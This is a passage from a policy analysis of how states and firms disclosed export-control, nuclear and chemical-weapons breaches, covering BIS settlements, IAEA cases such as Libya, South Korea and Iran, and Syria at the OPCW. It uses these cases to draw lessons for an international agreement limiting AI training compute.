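Cases can also take years. BIS alleged that Teledyne FLIR, a thermal camera maker, had supplied China from Sweden without the required authorisation. A 2018 review alerted the company that it had miscalculated the American content of its foreign-made products, and it later reported itself. It settled only in February 2026, agreeing to pay $1 million for 19 alleged violations, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Fines Teledyne FLIR $1 Million for Unlicensed China-Related Thermal Camera Exports* (2026). Some of the violations were more recent, but the case lasted longer than most AI models stay useful. If cases under a compute agreement took this long, the interim restrictions on a firm could matter more than its final penalty.

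### Do penalties discourage disclosure?

The Chinese subsidiary of Exyte, a German company that designs and builds factories, helped local suppliers deliver 884 items, mostly flowmeters and pressure gauges, to an SMIC plant. The items were not sensitive enough to appear on the American control list, and BIS accepted in its *Order Relating to Exyte Management GmbH* that the subsidiary had not realised that American rules covered sales between companies inside China. When the parent company learned of the transfers, it investigated them, hired outside lawyers and reported itself. BIS still imposed a penalty of $1.5 million, slightly more than half the value of the goods.

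The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke warns that companies may handle violations internally, rather than report them, if BIS punishes disclosure more aggressively. The concern is plausible because companies decide whether to disclose partly by looking at what happened to others, though a law firm advising such companies would naturally raise it. The firm also notes that penalties after disclosure remain rare and mostly concern high-priority cases involving China, Russia or semiconductors.

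In *Commerce Implements Regulatory Changes to Voluntary Self-Disclosure Process and Penalty Guidelines* (2024), BIS said that disclosures of significant violations rose by nearly 30% in the year after it announced its new policies, compared with the year before, and that useful tips about other companies rose by nearly 20%.

These figures are weak evidence. The United States was expanding its controls on Russia and on chips for China in the same period, so firms had more rules to break and more violations to report. BIS's new policies also combined the threat of higher penalties for not disclosing with simpler paperwork, and the totals don't show the effect of each separately. The figures also can't be used to answer the objection about Exyte, because BIS published them before it imposed any of the penalties in the table.

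A better defence of penalising firms that report themselves is that they can still have a strong incentive to do so, provided the penalty for staying silent is larger. Exyte could have faced a penalty of more than $5 million, according to Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape*. If BIS waived every penalty for firms that reported themselves, some would make illegal shipments and report them afterwards. But firms can respond to the incentive only if they know how large the penalty would have been without disclosure. BIS could help by publishing that figure with each settlement, and the agency overseeing an AI compute agreement could do the same.

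### New controls on AI chips

None of the firms in the table sold AI chips. In November 2026, however, BIS issued a rule that brings many more owners of AI chips under its controls. BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the existing restrictions. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

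Suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a large amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch estimate quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). BIS also extended its licensing requirements for advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a risk that buyers will pass the chips on.

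This threshold is too high to enforce the training cap in Scher and colleagues' draft. At the speed assumed in the invented case, 750 chips perform 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP per second and would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 15 days. A Chinese company could therefore rent slightly less than the threshold and still exceed the cap within a month.

The controls can also apply to chips that a data centre installed years ago. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an operator needs authorisation if it later begins to provide the restricted access. An operator could therefore break the rules by accepting a new customer, without moving any hardware. If it disclosed the breach, it could cut off the customer but could not recover the computing power already sold or any model the customer had trained.

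Operators that already serve such customers have a 90-day grace period, ending in mid-February 2027, to get a licence. After that, honest mistakes seem likely, because a customer's ownership may be hard to trace. Under the rule, if a data centre refuses to provide information about its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes. The same presumption in a compute agreement would stop chip sellers from protecting themselves by not asking questions.

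Doubts about the legal basis of the US rule on remote access to advanced AI chips could make firms slower to confess. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that its regulations did not cover the sale of computing power as a service. BIS had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. A data centre operator that expects a court to overturn the rule has a reason to delay admitting a breach. A compute agreement would face the same difficulty in any country where the government had signed it but the legislature had not yet passed the laws to implement it.

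### What a government can do to a firm

BIS can make credible offers of leniency because it can also enforce penalties. If Exyte did not pay its penalty within 75 days, it would owe interest and could lose its export licences. Applied Materials must carry out two audits of its compliance programme. If it breaks its settlement, it could lose its export rights for three years, according to Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026). The employees and executives responsible for its illegal shipments have left the company.

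The agency in charge of a compute agreement would have few of the powers over governments that export-control and sanctions authorities have over firms. It could not prosecute a state's officials, remove its ministers or make it pay a fine. Proving that a government had deliberately stayed silent would be especially hard, because investigators can demand a company's emails but a state is unlikely to hand over its cabinet papers.

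A national regulator can also make more reliable promises than an international agency. BIS agreed not to bring further proceedings over the transactions Exyte had disclosed, as long as the company kept to the settlement. The agreement left other American agencies free to act, but they all belong to one government, which can coordinate them. An international agency could promise to close its own case, but it could not stop a rival state from imposing sanctions.

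Control over supply is the power that would transfer best to an agreement limiting AI compute. Bosch and Exyte are German companies, and much of what they did took place outside the United States. They still had reason to settle, because losing access to American technology would have been costly. States that control the supply of chips could put the same pressure on a government that depends on imports. They might let it keep buying chips after it confessed to a breach, but impose a suspended ban that would take effect if it obstructed inspectors.

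This pressure weakens as a country learns to make its own chips. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China had ordered few of the H200 chips it could buy under licence because it was trying to build its own supply, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He thought China was probably many years behind. If it caught up, a ban on chip sales would give it little reason to confess.

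## Nuclear breaches that governments disclosed to inspectors

Several governments have admitted to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear programmes stay civilian, that they broke nuclear rules. States without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty must sign a safeguards agreement, which requires them to declare all their nuclear material and let IAEA inspectors check it. Like the administrator of a compute agreement, the IAEA cannot fine a government or prosecute its officials. Romania, Libya and South Korea reported work they had hidden, and the United Nations did not penalise any of them for it. North Korea and Iran gave incomplete accounts, and their cases went to the UN Security Council.

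### How the IAEA decides that a state has broken the rules

Article XII.C of the IAEA's founding Statute sets out the procedure for handling non-compliance, which Pierre Goldschmidt (2009), in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, divides into five steps. Inspectors report non-compliance to the IAEA's director general, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, a group of 35 member states. The Board then makes a formal finding, calls on the state to correct the breach, and reports it to all members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. The Board can take its three steps together or separately, and the Statute sets no deadline for reporting to the Council. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 but did not report it to the Council until February 2006.

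If a state fails to correct a breach within a reasonable time, the IAEA can cut off technical assistance, ask for equipment back and suspend the state's membership rights. Only the Security Council can impose binding sanctions.

Article XII.C does not provide for more lenient treatment of states that report their own breaches. However, the IAEA's own penalties apply only to states that fail to correct a breach, so a state that cooperates is unlikely to face them even if inspectors caught it. Any further leniency for self-reporting is up to the Board, which has mainly shown it by reporting cases to the Security Council "for information purposes". This puts the breach on record without asking the Council to act.

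Under the standard safeguards agreement, the Board may also report a state if the IAEA cannot verify that nuclear material has stayed out of weapons. John Carlson, then head of Australia's safeguards office, argues in *Defining Noncompliance* that the Board should judge on the balance of probabilities, because inspectors are unlikely to catch a state with a bomb. He thinks undeclared material should often be enough to presume diversion, and the state would then have to show that its purposes were peaceful. A compute agreement could likewise presume that the owner of a hidden cluster had used it for prohibited training, unless the owner's records showed otherwise.

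No document defines non-compliance. Carlson says the term cannot cover every breach, because minor cases would then fill the agendas of the Board and the Council. He would ask whether the hidden work could help produce weapons, whether the state meant to expand it, whether the state obstructed inspectors, and how well it had kept its past commitments. He would look especially closely at enrichment, which increases the share of uranium-235 in uranium, and reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used fuel. He counts concealment against a state but does not list self-disclosure as a separate factor in its favour.

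Lawyers also disagree about whether a state that breaks its safeguards agreement has broken the treaty itself. Carlson thinks it has, and the Carnegie Endowment's *Safeguards non-compliance is an NPT violation* (2009) argues the same. Arms Control Law's *Does Noncompliance with a CSA Per Se Constitute Breach of the NPT?* (2013) argues that the treaty only obliges a state to conclude a safeguards agreement, and that the agreement is a separate legal relationship. The drafters of a compute agreement could avoid this dispute by putting the declaration and inspection rules in the main text.

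### Romania reports its former regime

On 29 April 1992, Romania's government told the IAEA that scientists had secretly researched reprocessing under the communist regime that fell in 1989, and asked for a special inspection. According to a letter in the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1992), inspectors confirmed that experiments in December 1985 had separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms, 80,000 times that amount, as roughly enough for a bomb.

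The Board considered the case on 17 June, seven weeks after the report. It noted the non-compliance, thanked the government for revealing it and said it was satisfied with the corrective action. It then reported the matter to the Security Council for information.

The formal finding probably did very little harm to Romania's new leaders, because it concerned the conduct of the regime they had replaced. They also had no ongoing programme to give up.

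### Libya gives up its weapons programme

Libya disclosed far more extensive breaches. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) describes two decades of secret imports and experiments. Libya bought about two tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich, in 2000 and 2001. It also ordered 10,000 centrifuges from a black-market network run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, and received documents on how to design and build a nuclear weapon.

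Libya announced on 19 December 2003 that it would abandon its nuclear weapons programme. It had spent months in secret talks with Britain and the United States, and it wanted an end to American sanctions. In October, Western governments had intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Analysts still disagree about how much the interception influenced the decision, but Libya's leaders knew by December that those governments had discovered part of the programme.

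A compute agreement might or might not give credit for disclosure in such a case. Britain and the United States knew about some of the programme before Libya's announcement, but Libya still told the IAEA a great deal that was new. If drafters denied credit whenever any member state already had intelligence about a breach, a government in Libya's position would gain nothing from disclosing the rest.

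Libya then gave inspectors far more access than it was legally required to. From 29 December, it acted as if an Additional Protocol were already in force, an optional agreement that gives inspectors more information and lets them visit more places. Libya gave inspectors prompt access to every site, document and person they considered necessary. Britain and the United States helped to dismantle the equipment.

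On 10 March 2004, less than 12 weeks after the announcement, the Board found that Libya's past failures constituted non-compliance. In the same resolution, it praised Libya's cooperation and reported the matter to the Security Council "for information purposes only". Kofi Annan (2004) forwarded the resolution to the Council in *Letter dated 11 March 2004 from the Secretary-General*.

Libya's main rewards came from governments, and the IAEA could not have promised them. Goldschmidt notes that the United States stopped applying a sanctions law to Libya in April 2004 and removed it from the list of state sponsors of terrorism in June 2006. In January 2008, Libya took a seat on the Security Council. The disclosure worked partly because Libya had negotiated it with the governments whose reaction it feared most, so they had agreed to respond mildly.

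The technical checks took much longer. The IAEA did not report until September 2008, almost five years after the announcement, that the issues it had raised were no longer outstanding. Even then, it had not yet concluded that Libya had no undeclared nuclear material or activities. It also judged many of Libya's statements only "not inconsistent" with its findings, a phrase it uses when it has too little information to confirm a statement but nothing credible that contradicts it. Libya had few documents on some of its older work, so inspectors could not fully reconstruct the programme.

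Libya's first account was also incomplete. Inspectors learned from former employees of a middleman that Libya had sought designs for a heavy-water plant and other facilities. The timeline Libya gave them in December 2003 had left this out. Libya supplied more information when asked and kept giving inspectors access. The IAEA still described its cooperation as transparent, so the corrected omission did not discredit the disclosure.

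Libya had no working enrichment capability to surrender. It had never completed a centrifuge cascade, the linked set of machines needed for enrichment, and its advanced centrifuges had arrived without their rotating parts. In the extended reporting condition, Libya's k was therefore small, despite what it had paid.

The IAEA was also worried that much of the sensitive information from Khan's network, including weapons designs, existed in electronic form, which made it easier to use and share. Inspectors can remove centrifuges, but they can't easily account for every copy of a file, and the same is true of an AI model's weights.

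### South Korea's mixture of disclosure and detection

South Korea hid small nuclear experiments over about two decades. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) shows that the country reported some of them itself but admitted others only after inspectors had found evidence.

The IAEA had evidence of plutonium before South Korea admitted separating it. In November 1997, samples from shielded cells at a research reactor in Seoul contained two particles of irradiated uranium with traces of plutonium. The IAEA raised the matter in December 1999, but South Korea did not acknowledge any plutonium work. More samples confirmed the result in October 2003, and the IAEA asked for an explanation in December. On 31 March 2004, South Korea admitted that scientists had run a separation experiment in 1982. It had told the IAEA in 1983 that the fuel involved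 was unirradiated and had been discarded.

The IAEA asked in December 2002 and April 2003 to visit a laser laboratory in South Korea, which refused both times. South Korea's Additional Protocol took effect in February 2004. Inspectors visited the laboratory the following month but could not take samples, and South Korea maintained that its laser enrichment research used no nuclear material.

On 23 August 2004, South Korea reported that scientists at the laboratory had enriched uranium in 2000. The government said it had discovered this only in June, while preparing its declaration under the protocol. The scientists had produced about 200 milligrams of enriched uranium, which contained 10.2% uranium-235 on average and up to 77%. Natural uranium contains about 0.7%, and weapons typically use around 90%.

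The plutonium admission came after the breach had been detected. The enrichment report was closer to self-disclosure because inspectors had not yet proved anything, but their new powers had made discovery much more likely. The report resembles the disclosures by American factories that inspectors had already taken an interest in.

The August declaration was incomplete. South Korea had made about 154 kilograms of natural uranium metal in the 1980s, and some of this work emerged only through inspections. In October, it also reported an enrichment experiment from 1979 to 1981, after the IAEA asked about it based on published information.

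Access improved quickly after the August report. Inspectors arrived within a week and completed three missions by early November. They interviewed scientists, took samples and placed seals on the dismantled equipment. But South Korea said no operating records survived for the plutonium experiment. It also kept its expertise, and its research on other elements still involved lasers that could be suitable for enriching uranium.

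The Board discussed the case on 26 November. The chair concluded that South Korea's failure to report the work was a matter of "serious concern", but noted the small quantities involved and welcomed the country's cooperation (IAEA, 2004). The Board made no finding of non-compliance and did not report the case to the Security Council. According to Goldschmidt, the IAEA concluded in its report for 2007 that all of South Korea's nuclear material remained in peaceful use.

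### How inspectors checked South Africa's inventory

South Africa built and dismantled its nuclear weapons before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, so it broke no treaty commitment by making them. The treaty required it to declare its nuclear material but not its past weapons work. Its case is therefore evidence about verification but not about forgiving breaches.

*Nuclear verification in South Africa*, by three IAEA officials (von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, 1995), describes how inspectors tested the declaration. Inspections began in November 1991, and it took several months just to check that the declaration was correct. Inspectors compared operating records with accounts from the same period and analysed the type and quantity of the material. They also needed access to closed plants and old archives.

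Enrichment leaves evidence that helps inspectors check whether a declaration is complete, because the uranium-235 that enters a plant must come out somewhere. Suppose a plant processes 1,000 kilograms of natural uranium containing 7.11 kilograms of uranium-235. If inspectors find 995 kilograms of waste uranium that is 0.3% uranium-235, the waste accounts for about 2.99 kilograms. The other 4.12 kilograms must be in the remaining 5 kilograms of uranium, which would be about 82% enriched. An operator who declared only 3 kilograms of enriched uranium would have to explain the missing 2 kilograms.

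On 24 March 1993, President F. W. de Klerk announced that South Africa had once had a small nuclear arsenal. The IAEA added weapons specialists to its team and extended the investigation to the former weapons programme. The government let inspectors visit sites it had not declared, and the inspectors interviewed people who had worked on the programme. That year, they concluded that their findings matched South Africa's account.

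South Africa waited 20 months after joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to reveal that it had built nuclear weapons. By then, inspectors had already begun to suspect a weapons programme because the country held a large store of weapons-grade uranium metal. Waldo Stumpf, who ran South Africa's Atomic Energy Corporation, said the government had feared confrontational inspections like those in Iraq after the Gulf War. A state may therefore hesitate to disclose past work even when that work broke no rule and the weapons no longer exist.

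### North Korea's incomplete baseline declaration

North Korea submitted its baseline declaration in May 1992. It said that it had separated plutonium once, in 1990, and obtained about 90 grams.

IAEA samples contradicted North Korea's account of its plutonium production, showing that it had separated plutonium on several occasions, in different years. Separating plutonium from used fuel removes americium, which then builds up again as plutonium-241 decays at a known rate, so inspectors can estimate the date of a separation from the proportion of americium. *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), written by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, concluded that North Korea was hiding how much nuclear material it had produced.

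In February 1993, the IAEA asked to inspect two suspected waste sites in North Korea, which could have shown how much plutonium the country had made. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA (1993) told the Security Council that its Board had found North Korea in non-compliance on 1 April and had reported that inspectors could not rule out diversion of nuclear material. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June.

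North Korea declared that it had separated plutonium only once, which gave inspectors a specific claim to test. It seems to have underestimated how much they could learn from small samples. Chips and training runs leave no such chemical record, so a state might expect inspectors to be less likely to catch an incomplete declaration about computing.

### Iran's partial account and its long consequences

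Iran came closer than any other state to an explicit deal that offered leniency in return for disclosure. An opposition group exposed secret Iranian nuclear sites in August 2002. On 21 October 2003, Iran promised the foreign ministers of Britain, France and Germany that it would cooperate fully with the IAEA, correct its failures and suspend enrichment. Goldschmidt writes that diplomats took the ministers' reply to mean that the three would not seek to refer Iran to the Security Council in November if it kept its promises.

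The director general reported in November that Iran had concealed many nuclear activities and breached its obligations, but the Board did not report Iran to the Council at that time.

Iran's October account omitted work on advanced centrifuges. According to the Arms Control Association, an Iranian official told the Board in March 2004 that technical staff had thought the pledge covered only less advanced machines. In its resolution that month, the Board criticised the omissions but, as RFE/RL (2004) reported, effectively put off the threat of Security Council action until June.

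After further disputes, the Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005. Carlson argues that the breach had been clear since 2003. He thinks the finding came late because governments feared that Iran might stop cooperating or leave the treaty, and doubted that the Council could agree on a response. The delay kept negotiations going, but Iran avoided a formal finding for almost two years after giving an incomplete account.

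In September 2008, Iran still had not agreed to let inspectors visit centrifuge workshops and other sites they had asked to see in April, according to the IAEA (2008). Questions also remained about whether Iran's nuclear programme had a military side.

The IAEA returned to those questions as part of the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six other governments. That December, it concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to building a nuclear explosive device before the end of 2003, and had continued some of the work until 2009. The Board then closed its inquiry into possible weapons work, although Iran had never admitted to any. In effect, governments had agreed to stop pursuing Iran over its past work in return for future limits on its nuclear activities and inspections of them.

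Iran received this amnesty without confessing, and it did not settle the matter. Inspectors later found traces of uranium at places Iran had not declared. In May 2025, the IAEA reported new details about undeclared material and activities at four sites, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (2025). On 12 June, the Board found by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions, that Iran's failures to cooperate since 2019 constituted non-compliance.

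Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and UN sanctions returned in September. By November 2025, inspectors had been unable to check Iran's highly enriched uranium for five months, and the Board told Iran to account for it without delay.

Israel had prepared its attack for months, so the Board's finding probably did not cause it. But a government considering whether to confess to a breach could notice how quickly the attack followed the finding. The 2015 decision also suggests that an amnesty should require a full account of what happened. Without one, inspectors have no reliable starting point, and anything they discover later could be old work or a new breach.

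### Did the IAEA treat similar breaches alike?

The table compares the Board's decisions. It includes Egypt, which had left uranium, thorium and several experiments out of its declarations.

| State | How the breach came to light | Formal finding | Report to the Security Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romania | New government reported it | Yes, after 7 weeks | For information |
| Libya | Government announced it after secret talks | Yes, after 12 weeks | For information |
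| South Korea | Inspectors' samples and a government report | No | None |
| Egypt | Inspectors noticed published documents | No | None |
| North Korea | Samples contradicted its declaration | Yes, after 11 months | Full report |
| Iran | Opposition group exposed it, then a partial account | Yes, 23 months after the account | Full report |

The Board made a formal finding against Romania but not against South Korea or Egypt. If it had rewarded self-disclosure above all, it would have treated Romania the most mildly. The amount of material does not explain the difference either, since Romania's case involved only 100 milligrams of plutonium, a tiny amount.

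The suspected purpose of the work fits the Board's decisions better. In Carlson's comparison of the cases, there was evidence of a weapons purpose in every state with a formal finding except Iran, where the IAEA was still investigating. There was no such evidence in South Korea or Egypt. The states with a finding also differed in how much they cooperated. Romania and Libya opened their sites, and the Board reported them only for information. Carlson made his comparison after the decisions, so his factors may partly be a rationalisation of what the Board had already done.

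The journalist Gareth Porter accused the IAEA of favouring South Korea over Iran in *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (Global Issues, 2009). The IAEA had reported on both countries in the same week of November 2004. Porter argued that South Korea had admitted to doing everything Iran was found to have done up to 2003, and had enriched uranium to a level Iran had not reached. Yet the IAEA kept investigating Iran and imposed no consequences on South Korea. Porter also complained that the report on South Korea did not address whether the work had been military.

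But South Korea's and Iran's programmes differed greatly in scale and apparent purpose. South Korea's 200 milligrams of enriched uranium contained about 20 milligrams of uranium-235. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, more than a million times as much, as roughly enough for a bomb. South Korea had stopped the experiments and dismantled the equipment, while Iran was building a large enrichment plant. Goldschmidt found no indication of military involvement in South Korea and no grounds for concluding that it had a policy of concealment.

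Even so, Goldschmidt agrees that South Korea benefited from politics. The Board had not yet made a finding against Iran, whose violations were much more serious. South Korea was taking part in talks about North Korea's nuclear programme, so a referral would have been embarrassing. Goldschmidt considers both South Korea and Egypt clear cases of non-compliance. Porter's charge is therefore partly right. The difference in scale justified treating South Korea more mildly than Iran, but the Board could have done so by reporting the South Korean case for information, as it had with Romania and Libya.

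Iran cited the IAEA's different handling of other cases to argue that its own referral had no legal basis. If the parties to a compute agreement quietly overlooked an ally's illegal training run, the next violator could demand the same treatment.

These cases cannot show how often leniency leads governments to confess. Breaches that stayed hidden are missing from the record, as with cartels, and each known confession had several possible causes. Romania had a new regime, Libya wanted sanctions lifted, and South Korea faced inspectors with new powers. None of these governments gave up a working route to a bomb. This fits the prediction that leniency mainly attracts violators with little to lose, though governments with more to lose may have avoided detection.

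These cases show that the Board can formally record breaches without punishing the states that disclosed them. They also show that inspectors can need years to check a state's account, as they did in Libya despite unusually wide access.

### Standard consequences or case-by-case judgement

Goldschmidt, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, wants to make it harder for the Board to avoid finding states in non-compliance. Under his proposal, any special report by the director general about a particular state would count as a report of non-compliance unless it said otherwise. He also wants the Board to correct its decisions on South Korea and Egypt by formally recognising both as cases of non-compliance, praising the two states' cooperation and reporting the cases to the Security Council for information only.

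Goldschmidt proposes telling states in advance what consequences they would face, depending on what they did after being found in non-compliance. Under a binding Security Council resolution that applied to every country, a state that did not cooperate fully after such a finding would have to temporarily suspend enrichment, reprocessing and other sensitive work. Under another resolution, a state that announced its withdrawal from the treaty after the finding would have to surrender the materials and equipment it had received under its safeguards agreement.

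One objection is that if each special report amounted to an accusation, IAEA staff might avoid writing them and mention breaches briefly in their annual report instead. Goldschmidt thinks this unlikely, because covering up a problem that later proved serious would damage the IAEA's credibility. He also points to Libya as proof that a formal report need not lead to punishment.

Carlson calls this approach too rigid. He argues that the Statute requires the Board to exercise judgement, and that referring cases with no bearing on international security would trivialise non-compliance. He prefers agreed guidelines, which would make decisions more predictable without making them automatic. In practice the two men disagree mainly about modest breaches like Egypt's, since both want the Board to act consistently on serious ones.

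A compute agreement could use elements of both approaches. Suppose a state reports the run in the invented case. The agreement's council would have to record a breach, because the run is far above the limit. If the state secured the model and let inspectors in, the council would inform the other parties but impose no suspension. If the state refused access, it would lose the right to train large models until it cooperated. The council could decide that no formal finding was necessary for a run that exceeded the limit by 1% because of a counting error.

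Under Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, a finding of a breach can lead to military strikes, unlike a finding by the IAEA. Drafters would need to change the agreement to rule out the harshest responses for states that disclosed a breach and continued to cooperate.

They would also need to decide when the extra inspections end. Carlson argues that correcting the known breach is not enough, because its discovery suggests there could be other breaches. Carlson adds that a state may need a long programme of verification before other states trust it again. The IAEA returned Libya to routine inspections in 2008 while it was still looking for undeclared material. A compute agreement could similarly restore a state's access to chips once inspectors had checked the disclosed run and the firm's other clusters, while they continued to search for hidden sites.

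## Disclosed breaches of chemical, biological and missile treaties

In July 2026 Syria recovered its rights in the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), while inspectors were still looking for weapons that its former government had hidden. The OPCW administers the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons and requires every member to declare and destroy any it has. Like the IAEA, the OPCW sends its own inspectors. The treaty on biological weapons has no inspectors, and under the American and Soviet missile treaties, each side checked the other.

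### Syria's declaration under threat of attack

On 21 August 2013, a sarin attack hit the Ghouta suburbs of Damascus. The American government counted more than 1,400 deaths and threatened to bomb Syria. Russia then proposed that Syria place its chemical weapons under international control. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention on 14 September, and the United States did not attack. Because Syria had built its stockpile before it joined, its first submission to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) was a baseline declaration rather than an admission of a breach.

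Syria declared 26 locations linked to chemical weapons and, in a separate count, 27 production facilities. Inspectors have confirmed the destruction of all 27 facilities. Ships had carried roughly 1,300 tonnes of chemicals out of Syria by mid-2014, and other countries destroyed them. The threat of force led to the stockpile's removal from the country in under a year.

Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons programme was incomplete. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that inspectors have raised 26 issues about gaps and inconsistencies since 2014 and have resolved seven. The other 19 involve potentially large quantities of undeclared agents and munitions.

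Syria's declared chemicals later helped to expose the ones it had kept. Inspectors had sampled the declared chemicals, and in 2017 a joint OPCW and United Nations investigation found that sarin from an attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun contained impurities that matched the government's stock. Even an incomplete declaration can therefore be useful, because it gives inspectors something to compare with later evidence.

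Another OPCW team reported in April 2020 on three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used sarin in two of them and chlorine in the third, which hit a hospital. Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* reports that the OPCW's Executive Council inferred from this use that Syria's declaration could not have covered its whole programme. The parties to a compute agreement could similarly infer an undeclared training run from a model too capable to have come from any declared one.

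### Three conditions and a lost vote

In July 2020 the Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities used for the Ltamenah attacks, declare all the chemical weapons it still had, and resolve every outstanding issue about its original declaration, but Syria did none of these things.

The Conference of the States Parties, in which every member has a vote, responded in April 2021 by suspending Syria's rights to vote, stand for election to the Council and hold office in the organisation. No member had received this penalty before. Asharq Al-Awsat reported that the decision passed by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions, and that Russia, China and Iran voted against it. Syria remained a member with all its duties and could still attend meetings and submit documents.

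i24NEWS's *OPCW restores Syria's voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* calls the suspension largely symbolic, and it brought no full disclosure in the more than three and a half years before President Bashar al-Assad fell. The reporting condition from the economic models suggests why. Silence cost Assad's government a vote it could do without, while the first of the three conditions required it to identify the sites behind attacks on civilians. That would have given evidence to prosecutors. An agreement cannot expect a government to confess to a serious crime in return for a minor privilege.

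### What Syria's new government opened

Rebels overthrew Assad on 8 December 2024. The OPCW's director-general visited Damascus two months later, and inspectors began work in March 2025. *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons* (2025), an OPCW Council decision from October, credits the new government with providing unfettered access to sites and personnel, speeding up visas and helping with security.

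The OPCW has information about more than 100 suspected locations that Assad's government never declared. By May 2026, inspectors had visited more than 20 locations and judged that at least four might need declaring. That month, they reported finding dozens of undeclared aerial bombs and rockets at several sites in northern and central Syria. On 15 June, Syria amended its declaration to add facilities, materials, munitions and storage sites.

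Whether this counts as self-disclosure is debatable, as with Libya's nuclear programme. The OPCW had known for over a decade that the declaration was incomplete, but inspectors did not know which sites held weapons and could not have reached those sites without the government's help. Drafters of a compute agreement could settle such cases by giving credit for each newly revealed cluster or training run, even when inspectors already suspect that a state's declaration has gaps.

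The October decision lists problems that remained despite this willingness, including missing documents, a shortage of people who remembered the programme, and threats from remnants of the old regime and terrorist groups. It also mentions air strikes on suspected sites, which made it harder to preserve or assess what was there. Scher and colleagues' draft would allow military strikes on data centres in some circumstances, and a strike after a confession could likewise destroy the logs that inspectors need to check the confession.

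Evidence can also go missing while a government is cooperating. After inspectors visited locations near Aleppo in January 2026, the Syrian army began investigating the disappearance of 75 undeclared cylinders from one of them. A compute agreement could require a state to seal a hidden cluster on the day the state reports it, before anyone knows what the chips were used for.

### How Syria regained its rights

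Under the 2021 decision, Syria would recover its rights once the director-general reported that it had completed all three measures. The director-general reported on 24 May 2026 that Syria "had not completed any of these measures". Syria recovered its rights six weeks later because the members had changed the condition for restoring them.

The OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), which the Conference adopted in November, let the Council decide on reinstatement "taking into account any progress made". The Council restored all of Syria's suspended rights by consensus on 9 July 2026, with 67 states sponsoring the decision.

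| Condition set in 2020 | Position when Syria regained its rights |
|---|---|
| Declare the facilities behind the 2017 attacks | Not completed by 24 May; Syria declared further facilities in June |
| Declare all remaining chemical weapons | Not completed by 24 May; Syria declared further munitions in June, and the search continued |
| Resolve all outstanding issues | 7 of 26 resolved, 19 still open on 29 June |

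The decision fully restored compliance in only one of the three senses, membership rights. Abdulghany stresses that the decision did not accept Syria's declaration as complete or end any of its obligations. TASS's *OPCW reinstates Syria's rights under Chemical Weapons Convention* reports that on the same day the Council approved a plan to verify the destruction of some of the weapons, as well as agreements for monitoring two storage sites. Investigations of past attacks continued, and individuals can still face prosecution.

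Other states' confidence in Syria clearly rose, since the divided vote of 2021 gave way to a consensus. It is harder to tell how much of that confidence concerned chemical weapons. The day before the decision, the United States announced that it would remove Syria from its list of state sponsors of terrorism, according to AP (2026). Governments that wanted good relations with Damascus had reasons to support reinstatement whatever inspectors found. Syria did not think it was being treated normally yet. In November its delegation asked for a timetable to finish the inspections and end the exceptional measures against it, according to Arab News' *Syria outlines efforts to tackle Assad chemical weapons legacy at OPCW meeting*.

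The case for restoring rights early is that the original test could have taken years to meet. Inspectors visited about 20 locations in 14 months, a period that included a security shutdown, and at that pace another 80 would take more than four and a half years. The new government would have been penalized all that time for its predecessor's conduct, however much it cooperated.

The argument against this is that the OPCW gave up a source of pressure while 19 issues were still open, and showed that members could replace a condition they had found inconvenient. To limit this damage, both 2025 decisions include a statement that they set no precedent. But this means the next government that admits a breach can't count on similar treatment, so the wording does little to encourage other disclosures.

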